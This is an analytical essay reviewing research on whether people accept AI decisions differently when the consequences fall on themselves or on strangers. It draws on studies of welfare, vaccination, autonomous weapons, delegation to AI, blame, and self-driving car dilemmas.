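The algorithm got its lowest rating for police searches, the one decision of the three that resembles a sanction. This is consistent with Raviv's result. But the human's rating fell further, so the algorithm compared best with a human on police searches. A survey about algorithms alone would have shown resistance to AI in policing but missed the larger drop in the rating of human officers. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that the cause may be a general loss of trust in the police after repeated abuses, such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020.

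These results don't support the idea that people prefer AI for more distant strangers. Few American online workers are likely to be refugees, while many have been school applicants. The algorithm came slightly closer to the human for refugees than for applicants, but it came closest for police searches, which could happen in a participant's own neighbourhood. The scenarios also differed in many ways besides who was affected. For example, a board made the school decision, while a single officer made each of the others.

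Participants rated the algorithm alone as less fair overall than the human, although they expected the two to be about equally accurate, so expected mistakes do not explain the difference. They preferred a human who always checked the algorithm's analysis, partly because they expected this combination to be the most accurate. When the human checked only some cases, participants considered the procedure about as fair as a human working alone.

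After each scenario, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked participants how much they would want the procedure used if they were personally concerned, and how much they would want it used for the general public. Preferences for the four procedures did not seem to differ between the two questions, which implies a G close to zero. This is one of the few direct comparisons available for public decisions. But participants answered one question right after the other, and many may have given matching answers to seem consistent. The "general public" also includes the participant, and it is a poor description of the refugees in the last scenario. Participants might have answered differently if the second question had been clearly about strangers.

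### Strangers people like and dislike

People may also care whether a stranger deserves what the AI grants. For *Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate COVID-19 vaccinations?*, Lünich and Kieslich (2021) showed 1,602 Germans a vaccination plan in spring 2021, when Germany was still rationing Covid-19 vaccines. The plan put either teachers or prisoners first, and it came from either a computer system or the country's standing commission on vaccination. Both groups were at high risk of infection. Participants had already rated how much they liked the idea of early vaccination for various groups, averaging 4.31 out of 5 for teachers and 2.09 for prisoners.

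Lünich and Kieslich measured legitimacy by asking whether participants accepted, agreed with, recognised and were satisfied with the decision. Putting prisoners first lowered legitimacy by 0.66 points on a five-point scale. People who trusted the decider were no more forgiving of a plan that favoured prisoners. Lünich and Kieslich conclude that it also made no difference whether a human commission or an algorithm decided.

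Their published test is narrower than this conclusion because it compares how much trust softened the reaction to each decider, not how strong each reaction was. A moderate difference between the commission and the computer could therefore have gone unreported. Still, the results suggest that people objected mainly to the prisoners' place in the queue. They may also have resented their own place, since most Germans were still waiting for a vaccine and any group that went first would delay the rest.

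If the reaction was equally strong for both deciders, dislike of prisoners would lower both A(AI) and A(human) and cancel out in a comparison of the two. An AI could then seem illegitimate in a survey merely because it had helped an unpopular group. For example, taxpayers who disapprove of welfare claimants may dislike a welfare office's AI if it is generous and admire it if it is strict, without having any particular view of AI.

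The evidence is less clear on whether the same holds for migrants. The British conjoint experiment in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (2023) covered AI that processes applications for immigration visas and parking permits. Visa applicants are foreigners, while most people who want a parking permit are local residents. Being refused a visa is also far more serious than being refused a parking permit, so a difference in acceptance between the two could reflect the stakes rather than how people treat outsiders.

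### Foreign targets

Autonomous weapons are an extreme case of AI authority over outsiders, because the people they are meant to kill are usually foreign and often enemies. Surveys mostly find that these weapons are unpopular in the countries that would use them abroad. They might be popular there if people minded AI decisions less when the consequences fell on distant strangers.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the US and six European countries. Participants rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from finding supply routes in satellite images to running a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention". Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as the AI took over more of the decision. The fully autonomous defence system had the least support in every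 country.

People who expected AI to benefit society were more supportive of military AI, as were people with hawkish views on the use of force. Those who saw AI as riskier were also more supportive, contrary to Jungherr and colleagues' prediction. The researchers suggest that some people see military AI as dangerous but necessary. None of these findings depends on what people think of the targets, whom the survey describes only as enemies.

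Americans who support autonomous weapons seldom mention the people those weapons might harm when they explain their support. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), by the political scientist Charli Carpenter in Duck of Minerva, describes a survey in which 26% of Americans at least somewhat supported such weapons. Their most common reason was that the weapons would protect American troops. An analysis on the political-science site Good Authority likewise found that supporters talked about "our troops" and national security, and that few also expressed concern for foreign civilians.

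Wanting to protect one's own side could explain these answers, but not the opinions of the troops. In the 2013 survey, military personnel, veterans and their families opposed autonomous weapons more strongly than the general public did, and active-duty troops, whom the weapons are supposed to protect, opposed them most. Troops may know more about what can go wrong, or may object to giving up a decision that is now theirs.

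Opposition to autonomous weapons weakens when people hear a reason to want them. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) repeated a version of Carpenter's question and added scenarios that made the weapons seem more necessary. Support rose, and in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) he described public opposition as "contextual". Carpenter criticised his approach in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). Both findings can be right, because Carpenter measured people's initial opinions and Horowitz measured how much arguments could change them.

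Gallup found a similar shift in 2025. Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for conflicts with other countries by 48% to 39%, but 53% were in favour if other nations developed them first.

*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, tested opinion on autonomous weapons in the US, Brazil, Germany and China, with either a terrorist group or an aggressive state as the enemy. The researchers had noticed that earlier experiments often used terrorists, which might have inflated support. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, the enemy's identity had no significant effect. Information about the risk of misidentifying targets had similar effects in all four countries. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an earlier American experiment by three of the same researchers, also found that opinion depended mainly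 on how prone to error the weapons seemed.

None of these studies varies the nationality of the person targeted. A terrorist group and an aggressive state are both outsiders, and people may see no reason to treat one enemy more gently than the other. Polls about domestic uses of AI don't provide the missing comparison. In ARI's *AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026), which a US campaign group commissioned, 76% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI could enable unprecedented government surveillance of Americans. Without the same question about foreigners, we can't tell whether Americans object to AI surveillance in general or only to being watched themselves.

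Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, quotes a warning from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, that remote weapons can reduce people "to data points". It may be easier to think of a foreigner this way than a fellow citizen, so people might accept AI authority more readily over foreigners. An experiment could test this by changing only an armed suspect's nationality and keeping the threat and the risk of error the same. It would also need a version with a human operator, because people may be readier to let soldiers kill foreigners too.

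## Handing decisions about others to an AI

The head of the welfare office won't be claiming benefits, but unlike the taxpayer, she can put the AI in charge. She decides and the claimants bear the consequences, so her reasons for choosing the AI may have little to do with theirs. She may think it makes fewer mistakes than her caseworkers. She may also find refusals easier to live with if she didn't make them, or expect less blame if they are wrong.

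Economists study how people delegate decisions about others by giving participants a task that affects somebody else and letting them hand it over. Results conflict on whether people prefer to delegate to a machine or to another person.

### Reluctance in 2018, demand in 2026

Gogoll and Uhl (2018), in *Rage against the machine*, found that people hesitated to delegate tasks to a machine when the result affected third parties. Impartial observers were also fairly critical of those who did. Neither distrust of the machine nor doubts about its usefulness could explain the pattern, so Gogoll and Uhl concluded that people dislike the use of machines in moral matters in itself.

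*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) found the reverse in two experiments with 5,639 people in total. Participants chose between donating $5 for a mosquito net that would protect one child from malaria and donating $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The net was the default if a participant did nothing for 20 seconds. The researchers carried out the decisions of about one participant in ten, and nobody's own pay depended on the choice.

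Before choosing, half of the participants could hand the decision to an AI, and the other half could hand it to another participant, whose own choice the researchers would copy. Delegating therefore put no burden on the other person. Those who delegated would never learn which charity got the money.

| Share who delegated | To an AI | To another participant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Study 1 (800 people, mostly students) | 17% | 6.75% |
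| Study 2 (German and US samples) | 27.8% | 18.3% |

Most participants kept the decision, but among those who gave it up, the AI was clearly more popular. The difference did not depend on country, age or gender. In Study 1, it also mattered little whether participants chose a donation to make or a donation voucher to destroy.

Different tasks may explain some of the disagreement with Gogoll and Uhl. Their participants delegated a mathematical task, where a wrong answer would show that the delegate had failed, whereas nobody can show that an AI was wrong to prefer vitamins to mosquito nets. People have also become much more used to AI since 2018.

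Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the reluctance was already missing in 2019, when Feier, Gogoll and Uhl ran the experiment reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022). In it, 149 people solved ten visual puzzles, and each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. Some could delegate to a person and others to an algorithm programmed to perform as well as the people in the room. Of those offered the algorithm, 56.2% delegated, compared with 46.1% of those offered a person.

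Feier and colleagues report no significant difference, and with so few people the gap could easily be due to chance. But the gap of 10 percentage points is about the same as the one Hüholt and Szech found with a sample almost 40 times as large. The two results are compatible, and the 2018 experiment seems to be the exception. Feier and colleagues showed participants how often each delegate made mistakes, which may have reassured those who would otherwise have avoided the algorithm. However, Gogoll and Uhl had found that doubts about usefulness did not explain the earlier reluctance, which counts against this explanation.

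In both newer experiments, the human alternative to the AI was another participant. The head of a welfare office would be choosing between an AI and trained caseworkers, and people are usually less keen on AI when the alternative is an expert. Hüholt and Szech argue that expertise matters less in a moral dilemma with no correct answer. This is reasonable for the donation decisions they studied, but less so for benefit claims, many of which have a correct answer under the rules.

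Hüholt and Szech also interpret their result as a sign that people become more favourable to AI when they have to make the decision themselves. Their experiments can't test this directly, because every participant had to decide. They also can't measure the self-other gap, G, because the outcomes always fell on children far away. That would have required a second version in which the decision affected the participant, such as a choice between two uncertain payments to herself.

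### When the donation is real

Hüholt and Szech think that AI offers people a convenient way to escape responsibility for their decisions. They argue that choosing which children to help is a burden, and that people will pass it on if they can. Economists call this *responsibility shifting* and had already observed it when people delegated to other people. Hüholt and Szech also argue that delegators need a justification, since they don't want to think of themselves as shirking. Delegators can't easily claim that a random stranger has better moral judgment than they do, but an AI's moral judgment is much harder to assess, so they can persuade themselves that it is good.

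To test the first step, the researchers told about half the participants in Study 2 that the donation was only hypothetical. These participants had no real responsibility to escape, so they should have delegated less.

| Share who delegated in Study 2 | To an AI | To another participant | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothetical donation | 25.9% | 20.7% | 5.3 |
| Real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% | 13.8 |

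When a real donation was at stake, people were more willing to delegate to the AI, as expected, but less willing to delegate to another person. The two changes nearly cancelled out, so delegation did not increase overall. Hüholt and Szech had not predicted the drop in willingness to delegate to a person, which accounted for more than half of the growth in the AI's lead.

If people had only wanted to avoid the burden of deciding, they should have been as willing to hand the decision to another person as to an AI. Hüholt and Szech suggest that participants thought, "if a human decides, it should be me". An AI may have seemed like a different kind of procedure, one that did not raise the question of why one person should choose rather than another. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers proposed it after seeing them.

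For the second step, all participants rated three statements about what AI can do, such as make good moral decisions. The average rating was 2.63 out of 5 among people who could delegate a hypothetical donation to an AI, and 2.81 among those who could delegate a real one. Among people who could delegate only to another participant, it was 2.47 in both cases. Making the donation real therefore raised people's opinion of AI only when they could delegate to one. Hüholt and Szech call this a self-serving change of belief, because only those people could use a higher opinion of AI to justify delegating to it.

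The change is small, at 0.18 points on a five-point scale (Cohen's *d* = 0.17), and even the higher average is below the midpoint of 3. People became at most slightly less sceptical of AI as a moral judge, without persuading themselves that it is a good one.

The same pattern could also arise without self-deception. A participant might reason that a university would let an AI give away real money only if the AI was reasonably competent. She would learn less from a hypothetical offer and nothing from an offer that did not mention AI. Ratings were slightly higher even with a hypothetical offer of an AI than with no offer of one (2.63 against 2.47), although the hypothetical offer involved no real decision to avoid.

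Hüholt and Szech compared everyone who could delegate a real donation to the AI, because comparing only those who delegated could not separate people who changed their minds from people who had always thought well of AI. This makes the comparison fair, but about 70% of the people with the option decided for themselves and had nothing to justify. It is therefore unclear whose opinion rose, and whether their better opinion of AI served as an excuse.

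In Study 1, 44.1% of participants who delegated to the AI said that it would make a better decision, and 19.1% said that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to the human, the figures were 3.7% and 44.4%. In absolute numbers, 13 participants in the AI half of the sample and 12 in the human half cited responsibility, while 30 expected a better decision from the AI and only one expected a better decision from the human. Most of the additional delegations to the AI therefore came with an expectation of a better decision, which is hard to explain by a wish to escape responsibility alone.

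Hüholt and Szech suspect that many of these claims were rationalisations. Participants had little basis for them, because the researchers had told them nothing about how the AI worked. It was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had kept the decision, so it imitated the human judgment that some people hoped it would improve on.

Other findings better fit the idea that people delegate to shift responsibility. In Study 2, 41.0% of people who found the choice very difficult delegated it, compared with 16.8% of those who found it very easy. Delegators also felt less responsible, and the difference was larger when they had delegated to an AI. But Hüholt and Szech acknowledge that people who already feel little responsibility may be more willing to delegate.

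### Deciding on behalf of somebody else

The head of the welfare office also answers to a minister, who answers to voters. Someone who acts for others and must answer to them may be more careful about handing a decision to an AI than someone who answers only to herself.

In *Only a Coward hides behind AI?*, Freisinger and Schneider (2021) studied the delegation of layoff decisions to AI through two experiments and a set of interviews. People deciding on somebody else's behalf were less willing to delegate the decision to an AI than people deciding on their own. *Are we delegating responsibility to AI?* (2026), an article from Schneider's Austrian university, FHV, explains that responsibility towards third parties matters most to those who act for others.

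The finding is better read as evidence about accountability than as a negative self-other gap, in which people accept AI for themselves and protect others from it. People who must answer to someone else seem to delegate less. "On their own behalf" describes whom the decider acts for, not who bears the result. A business owner who cuts jobs at her own firm acts on her own behalf, and a hired manager who does so acts on the owner's, but the employees lose their jobs in both cases.

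This need not contradict the donation experiments. Hüholt and Szech's participants chose for children they would never meet, and nobody would ask them to defend the choice. Hüholt and Szech report that Freisinger and Schneider's interviews also suggested that relief from responsibility was the main motive for delegating to AI. People may want that relief but still hesitate to delegate if they expect to be asked why they left the decision to a machine.

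Freisinger and Schneider also asked what people affected by the decision wanted, and summaries of this finding differ. Hüholt and Szech write that affected people favoured human deciders when the decider acted on her own behalf. According to the abstract of the 2024 journal version, reprinted in TU Ilmenau's *Neue Journalveröffentlichung im European Management Journal*, affected people "do not generally prefer humans to AI". FHV likewise reports that many affected people did not automatically prefer a human.

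Both descriptions could be accurate if affected people preferred a human in one situation but not in the other. The researchers' own wording is the safer guide to the overall result, and it contradicts the simple story that deciders want AI and the people they decide about want humans. In the layoff experiments, some of the hesitation came from the deciders. Still, "not generally" is weaker than "not at all", so the result does not show that employees don't care who dismisses them.

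### Blame after something goes wrong

A decider who expects trouble may care less about her own conscience than about other people's reactions. The puzzle experiment by Feier and colleagues measured those reactions by letting each participant add up to €4 to the pay of the person whose choice affected her bonus, or take up to €4 away. She decided the amount in advance for each possible case, depending on whether that person had used their own answers or delegated, and whether the result was a success or a failure.

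On average, people gave rewards even after failures, so "punishment" here mostly means a smaller reward. Participants who could delegate to the algorithm received an average of 85 cents when their own answers failed and €1.30 when the algorithm's did. This 44-cent difference is unlikely to be due to chance. When the delegate was human, participants received only 10 cents more for the delegate's failures than for their own, a difference that could be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that decision-makers can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people.

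The evidence for that comparison is weak. The researchers tested each difference separately but not whether 44 cents was reliably more than 10, and a rough calculation from their published figures suggests that chance could explain the gap. People also earned an extra 32 cents for delegating to the algorithm when it succeeded. That difference could be chance too, but it is not much smaller than the one after failures. Perhaps participants slightly approved of using the algorithm whatever happened, rather than accepting it as an excuse.

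In this experiment, the people who bore the consequences of the decisions handed out the rewards, whereas the critical judges in the 2018 experiment were impartial observers. Those affected may have been more forgiving than the observers, although the tasks also differed. If deciders did gain some protection from blame, few seem to have noticed it. The number of puzzles participants thought they had got wrong best predicted whether they delegated, so they were apparently trying to secure the bonus for the other person.

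People might also use AI to excuse their own actions to themselves. Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, tested this in three experiments with 1,259 people, who judged imaginary wrongs involving both a human and an AI. In the first, a Tesla owner chose an "Assertive" driving mode and the car hit a pedestrian. Participants who imagined being the owner rated themselves at −32.6 on a scale from −50 (very bad, or a lot of blame) to +50. Those who read about an owner called Alex rated Alex at −36.0. Participants also rated the car as more capable of perceiving and planning when it was their own (3.9 out of 7) than when it was Alex's (3.5).

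The second experiment shows the excuse more clearly. One person consulted Delphi, an online program that gives moral verdicts, then split $10 with a stranger and kept $8.

| Average judgment, from −50 to +50 | Oneself | Another person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi had called the split ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| Delphi had called the split unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

People judged themselves more leniently than they judged another person when the AI had approved the selfish split, accepting its approval more readily as their own excuse. When they had ignored the AI's warning, they judged themselves more harshly than the other person. This second result surprised Dong and Bocian, and it means that consulting an AI does not always make things easier for the person who does it.

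In the third experiment, participants judged a man or a woman who had made the same selfish split. When Delphi had approved the split, they judged someone of their own gender less harshly (−0.5) than someone of the other gender (−7.6). When no AI was involved, the ratings hardly differed (−9.9 and −8.6). The insider here is the wrongdoer rather than the victim, so the experiment didn't test whether people accept AI decisions over outsiders. But it raises the possibility that citizens will excuse an official from their own group more readily if she followed an AI.

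That result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Dong and Bocian's analysis seems to count each person's two ratings as separate pieces of evidence, which makes chance look like a less likely explanation than it is, and the third result was already close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. None of the three experiments included a human adviser, so a friend who says that keeping $8 is fine might provide just as good an excuse as Delphi.

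*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) did include a human for comparison, and its results suggest the opposite. In four experiments with 1,801 people, a bank employee worked on loan applications with either an AI or a human colleague. An audit then found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not establish which member was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100. In the last experiment, 601 people imagined either being the employee or watching an employee called Jo.

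| Average responsibility given to the employee | Working with an AI | Working with a colleague | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The employee is oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |
| The employee is Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |

People took less than half of the responsibility when they shared it with a colleague but more than half when they shared it with an AI. The difference was about as large when they judged Jo instead of themselves. They were easier on themselves than on Jo, as Dong and Bocian would expect. But the gap was 8.5 points with an AI partner and 9.8 points with a human one, so having an AI partner did not increase this leniency. The self-serving pattern in Dong and Bocian's first experiment may therefore have little to do with AI.

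Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is autonomy. People see an AI as working within limits set by others, and the human as the one who could have stepped in. In their second experiment, ratings of autonomy accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which an AI partner raised the employee's share of responsibility. The researchers measured these ratings but did not vary them, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. They also let participants divide responsibility between only two parties, when many might have preferred to blame the bank or the company that built the AI.

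In an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp, which Feier and colleagues cite, players of a game divided money and shared the decision with either a machine or another person. They felt about as responsible and as guilty with the machine as with the person.

These results are easier to reconcile if working alongside an AI differs from handing it the decision. Hüholt and Szech's delegators gave up the choice completely and felt less responsible. Nyilasy and colleagues' employees worked alongside the AI, and each was the only person available to blame. Feier and colleagues mention the term *moral crumple zone* for someone in that position, who takes the blame for a failure she could hardly have prevented, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash.

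In a welfare office, then, a caseworker who signs off on an AI's refusals might take more blame than one who works with a colleague, while the head of the office who installed the AI might take less. This is a guess, because none of these experiments included both roles. If it is right, the people who can introduce an AI and the people who have to work with it could have opposite interests, even though both make decisions about strangers.

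### Advice that officials already agree with

A caseworker who can overrule the AI also influences how much authority it has over each claimant. Suppose the AI wrongly flags ten honest claims from each of two ethnic groups. The caseworker looks closely at the flags on her own group and overrules six of them, but she overrules only two of those on the other group. Four honest claimants from her own group lose their money, compared with eight from the other, although the AI treated the groups alike. The AI has more authority over outsiders than over insiders because the caseworker defers to it more often in outsiders' cases.

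*Selective adherence* is the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches what one already believes, including stereotypes. It differs from *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice whatever it is, even when other evidence contradicts it. Automation bias would hurt insiders and outsiders equally if the AI made equally harmful mistakes about both.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested in the Netherlands for automation bias and for a tendency to follow predictions that match stereotypes. They gave participants a prediction about teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence, and said that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, in both this experiment and a second one, so there was no sign of automation bias. The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic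 background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

They did this to a similar extent whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Prejudice affected how people used advice in general, and an official with a biased human adviser would pose the same problem. Selective adherence is therefore not evidence that people favour AI authority over outsiders more than human authority over them. It does weaken the common argument that an unbiased algorithm will make an office's decisions unbiased, because those decisions also depend on when officials choose to follow its advice.

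Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with civil servants and again found no automation bias, but this time they found no selective adherence either. They suggest that a recent scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. If Alon-Barkat and Busuioc are right, selective adherence may return as memories of the scandal fade. But civil servants may also be more careful than the general public, or the earlier finding may have been a fluke, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

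*‘Just like I thought’* (2023) provides some further evidence, though not about ethnicity. In its experiment, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust. Officers who rely on their own judgment can catch an AI's mistakes, but they can also reject its correct recommendations out of prejudice.

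## Testing whether the differences are principled or self-serving

A caseworker who overrules the AI more often for her own ethnic group may be prejudiced, or she may know that group's circumstances better and spot more of the AI's mistakes. Her decisions could look the same either way, so to tell which, a researcher would have to watch her handle claimants from another group whose circumstances she knows equally well.

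A difference in how someone treats two cases is *principled* if it rests on a reason based on the cases themselves that she would still apply with the positions reversed, and *self-serving* if she would drop that reason once it stopped helping her or her group. Suppose a taxpayer accepts an AI for strangers' benefit claims because most claims are simple. If she lost her job and had to file a simple claim herself, she would still accept the AI if her view was principled, but would ask for a caseworker if it was self-serving.

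A preference can benefit the person who holds it and still be principled. The claimant whose hours changed wants a caseworker for herself. If she thinks anyone whose hours changed should get one, she passes the test.

Let D(*x*, self) be how much a person prefers the AI to a human in her own case when it has features *x*, and let D(*x*, others) be the same preference for a stranger's case with those features. For a principled person, the two are equal. Her self-other gap, G, can still be large, but only because she thinks her case has different features from other people's. The features must also be relevant to the decision. Otherwise, she could justify any gap by citing a feature that only her case has, such as her address. Passing the test doesn't make her right, since people can apply a bad principle consistently.

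### Rival explanations

Five explanations for a gap between insiders and outsiders make different predictions.

| Explanation | Expected G | What should remove the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-interest | Positive if the human would favour the respondent, negative if the AI would | Hiding who gains |
| Group loyalty | The same, but for the respondent's group | Hiding which group gains |
| Better knowledge of one's own situation | Usually positive | Knowing as much about the stranger |
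| Higher stakes in one's own case | Positive if people trust AI less with serious decisions | Matching the stakes |
| People may accept a risk for themselves but not impose it on others | Negative | The others' consent |

The last explanation predicts less AI for others than for oneself. The head of the welfare office might let an AI handle her own tax refund, because that risk is hers to take, but refuse to impose the same risk on claimants. If she rates the AI 10 points above a human for herself and 10 points below for claimants, her G is −20. Nobody can use this principle to defend wanting AI for strangers and a caseworker for oneself. The principle also isn't an objection to AI as such, since a careless caseworker imposes risks too. G should therefore be negative only among people who think the AI is the riskier choice.

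Loyalty is hard to classify as principled or self-serving. A mother who puts her own child first passes the reversal test if she believes every parent is entitled to do the same. Even self-protection can pass if the person grants everyone else the same right. A person fails the test by claiming an exemption for themselves while expecting others to follow the rule.

### Changing places in a self-driving car

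Self-driving cars suit this test well, because the person who buys one is a passenger in her own car and a pedestrian in front of everybody else's. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys with 1,928 Americans in total. They described a car that must either stay on course and kill pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger. They call a car *utilitarian* if its program minimises the number of deaths, whoever dies, and self-protective if it saves its passengers however many other people die.

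In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also rated how cars should be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. They were less sure that manufacturers would do this (median 70). Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second survey, only 23% of participants approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

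In the third survey, some of the 259 participants imagined riding with a family member. They thought the sacrifice less moral than people who imagined riding alone did, but on average still rated it above the midpoint. But the median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice the participant and the relative was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a self-protective car.

The fourth survey comes closest to the reversal test. Its 267 participants each divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car, first by how moral each way was, then by how comfortable they would be with other people's cars working that way, and finally by how likely they were to buy such a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but only 33 for likelihood of buying.

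A participant who thought that everyone may protect themselves would have been comfortable with everyone having a self-protective car. These participants tended to want utilitarian cars around them but were less keen to ride in one, and that exemption fails the test. But 33 points is a third of the budget, and we can't tell from medians how many individuals held both views. The questions also differed in more than whose car it was, because being comfortable with a car takes less commitment than buying one.

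Bonnefon and colleagues call this a *social dilemma*, a situation in which everyone is tempted to do what leaves everyone worse off. For example, suppose each person in a town owns one car and walks as much as everyone else. Once in a million car-years, a car must kill either its one passenger or five pedestrians. The table gives one resident's yearly risk, per million, of dying in such a crash.

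| Invented figures | Everyone else's car is utilitarian | Everyone else's car is self-protective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her car is utilitarian | 1 | 6 |
| Her car is self-protective | 0 | 5 |

Whatever the others do, she lowers her own risk by 1 if she buys the self-protective car. If everyone reasons this way, they all face a risk of 5, when they could have had a risk of 1.

A law that required utilitarian cars would solve the problem, and in this example a selfish resident should vote for it. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that whether a safety measure is in someone's interest depends on the risks she faces when the decision is made, not on whether she later has an accident. Someone who flies because flying is safer than sailing has chosen well even if her plane crashes. By this standard, the law benefits every resident, including those who later die because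 of it.

Bonnefon and colleagues' participants did not want the law to require the sacrifice. In the fifth survey, 376 people were more willing to require it of an algorithm than of a human driver, but average agreement was below the midpoint for both. In the sixth, 393 people gave a median likelihood of 59 for buying an unregulated car and 21 for buying one whose program the government had regulated. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that such a law might increase deaths overall by delaying the adoption of safer cars.

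Self-interest explains the buying more easily than the opposition to the law. Some people might oppose the law out of self-interest because they rarely walk. In the example, someone who walks less than a fifth as much as average would be safer without it. Others may object to a government deciding that anyone must die, which is closer to the principle against imposing risks. Or participants may have forgotten that they are pedestrians too.

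### Reminding people that they walk

In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Martin, Kusev and van Schaik tested that last possibility. They objected that Bonnefon and colleagues had shown people the crash only from the passenger's perspective. In their first experiment, 300 people divided £50,000 between a car that would swerve to save ten pedestrians and one that would stay on course to save its passenger. Some participants read about themselves and others about a stranger called Sam. In some versions that person was the passenger, and in others they could be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians.

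| Extra money for the car that saves the pedestrians | The story is about oneself | The story is about Sam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person is the passenger | −£10,040 | +£10,640 |
| The person could be the passenger or a pedestrian | +£30,027 | +£32,813 |

When the person was the passenger, participants favoured the self-protective car for themselves and the utilitarian car for Sam. This difference nearly vanished when the person could be on either side. The comparison is cleaner than the one in the earlier surveys because everyone answered the same question about money. Martin and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with 300 people and an unnamed stranger.

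They conclude that the dilemma came from showing people only one perspective, and so that the selfishness was partly an artefact of the question. But showing both perspectives also changes the question. A real buyer is hardly ever a pedestrian in front of her own car. In the town above, remembering that she walks gives a resident a reason to care what other people buy, but the self-protective car remains the safer purchase for her. Participants who might be either the passenger or the pedestrian were choosing which car they wanted on the road, and that choice poses no dilemma.

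The story also left unclear how likely a participant was to be the passenger or a pedestrian. Martin and colleagues treat the two as equally likely. But ten of the eleven people in the story were pedestrians, so a participant could have put her chance of being one at about 91%. For her, the utilitarian car would also have been the selfish choice.

### Assigning people to the road or the car

Researchers can also assign people one role at random instead of reminding them of both. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) asked Americans to imagine being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer when a car had to kill either one passenger or one pedestrian. Those in the pedestrian role chose to sacrifice the pedestrian 22.8% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those in the passenger role and 30.7% for observers.

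If everyone had been purely selfish, passengers would always have sacrificed the pedestrian and pedestrians never would have, a difference of 100 points. The actual difference was 9.6 points. Passengers were barely more likely than observers to sacrifice the pedestrian, and about two thirds of passengers chose their own death over the pedestrian's. In the next three online studies, passengers were again more likely than pedestrians to sacrifice the pedestrian, while in the last two the difference could have been due to chance.

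Participants preferred to spare the pedestrian when one life was at stake on each side. To check whether they merely liked to see the car change course, Frank and colleagues reversed the scenario so that the car was already heading for the barrier and would kill its passenger unless it swerved. This made no detectable difference. The principle about imposing risks could explain the preference, because the passenger chose to get into the car, while the pedestrian did not choose to have it come at her. Guidelines from an ethics commission of the German transport ministry contain such a rule: people who did not create a traffic risk must not be sacrificed to save those who did.

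People can accept this asymmetry from either side, and many of the passengers in Frank and colleagues' study seem to have done so. Their acceptance may be more reflex than conviction, though. Participants who had five seconds to answer sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5% of the time, compared with 36.5% for those who had time to think. That difference is larger than the one between passengers and pedestrians.

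Ordinary people are also less strict than the commission. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, assigned 1,390 people in Germany to the same three roles in four experiments and varied the number of lives on each side from one to ten. Passengers were always the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, and pedestrians the most willing. But both passengers and pedestrians became more willing to sacrifice themselves as the number of people on the other side rose.

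Participants might have given noble answers to avoid looking selfish. Mayer and colleagues therefore ran a fifth experiment with an indirect questioning method, which adds random noise to the answers so that nobody can tell what any individual chose. They found no sign that embarrassment had inflated people's stated willingness to sacrifice themselves. The method can't rule out that people sincerely overestimate their own courage.

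Averages may hide differences in how people decide. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* reports an experiment in which participants chose to sacrifice themselves in 52% of trials to save two people and in about 70% to save five or more. Some always saved themselves, some always sacrificed themselves, and others switched as the numbers grew. Only the last group was weighing lives against each other. A moderate average self-serving bias could therefore come from a minority who always saved themselves.

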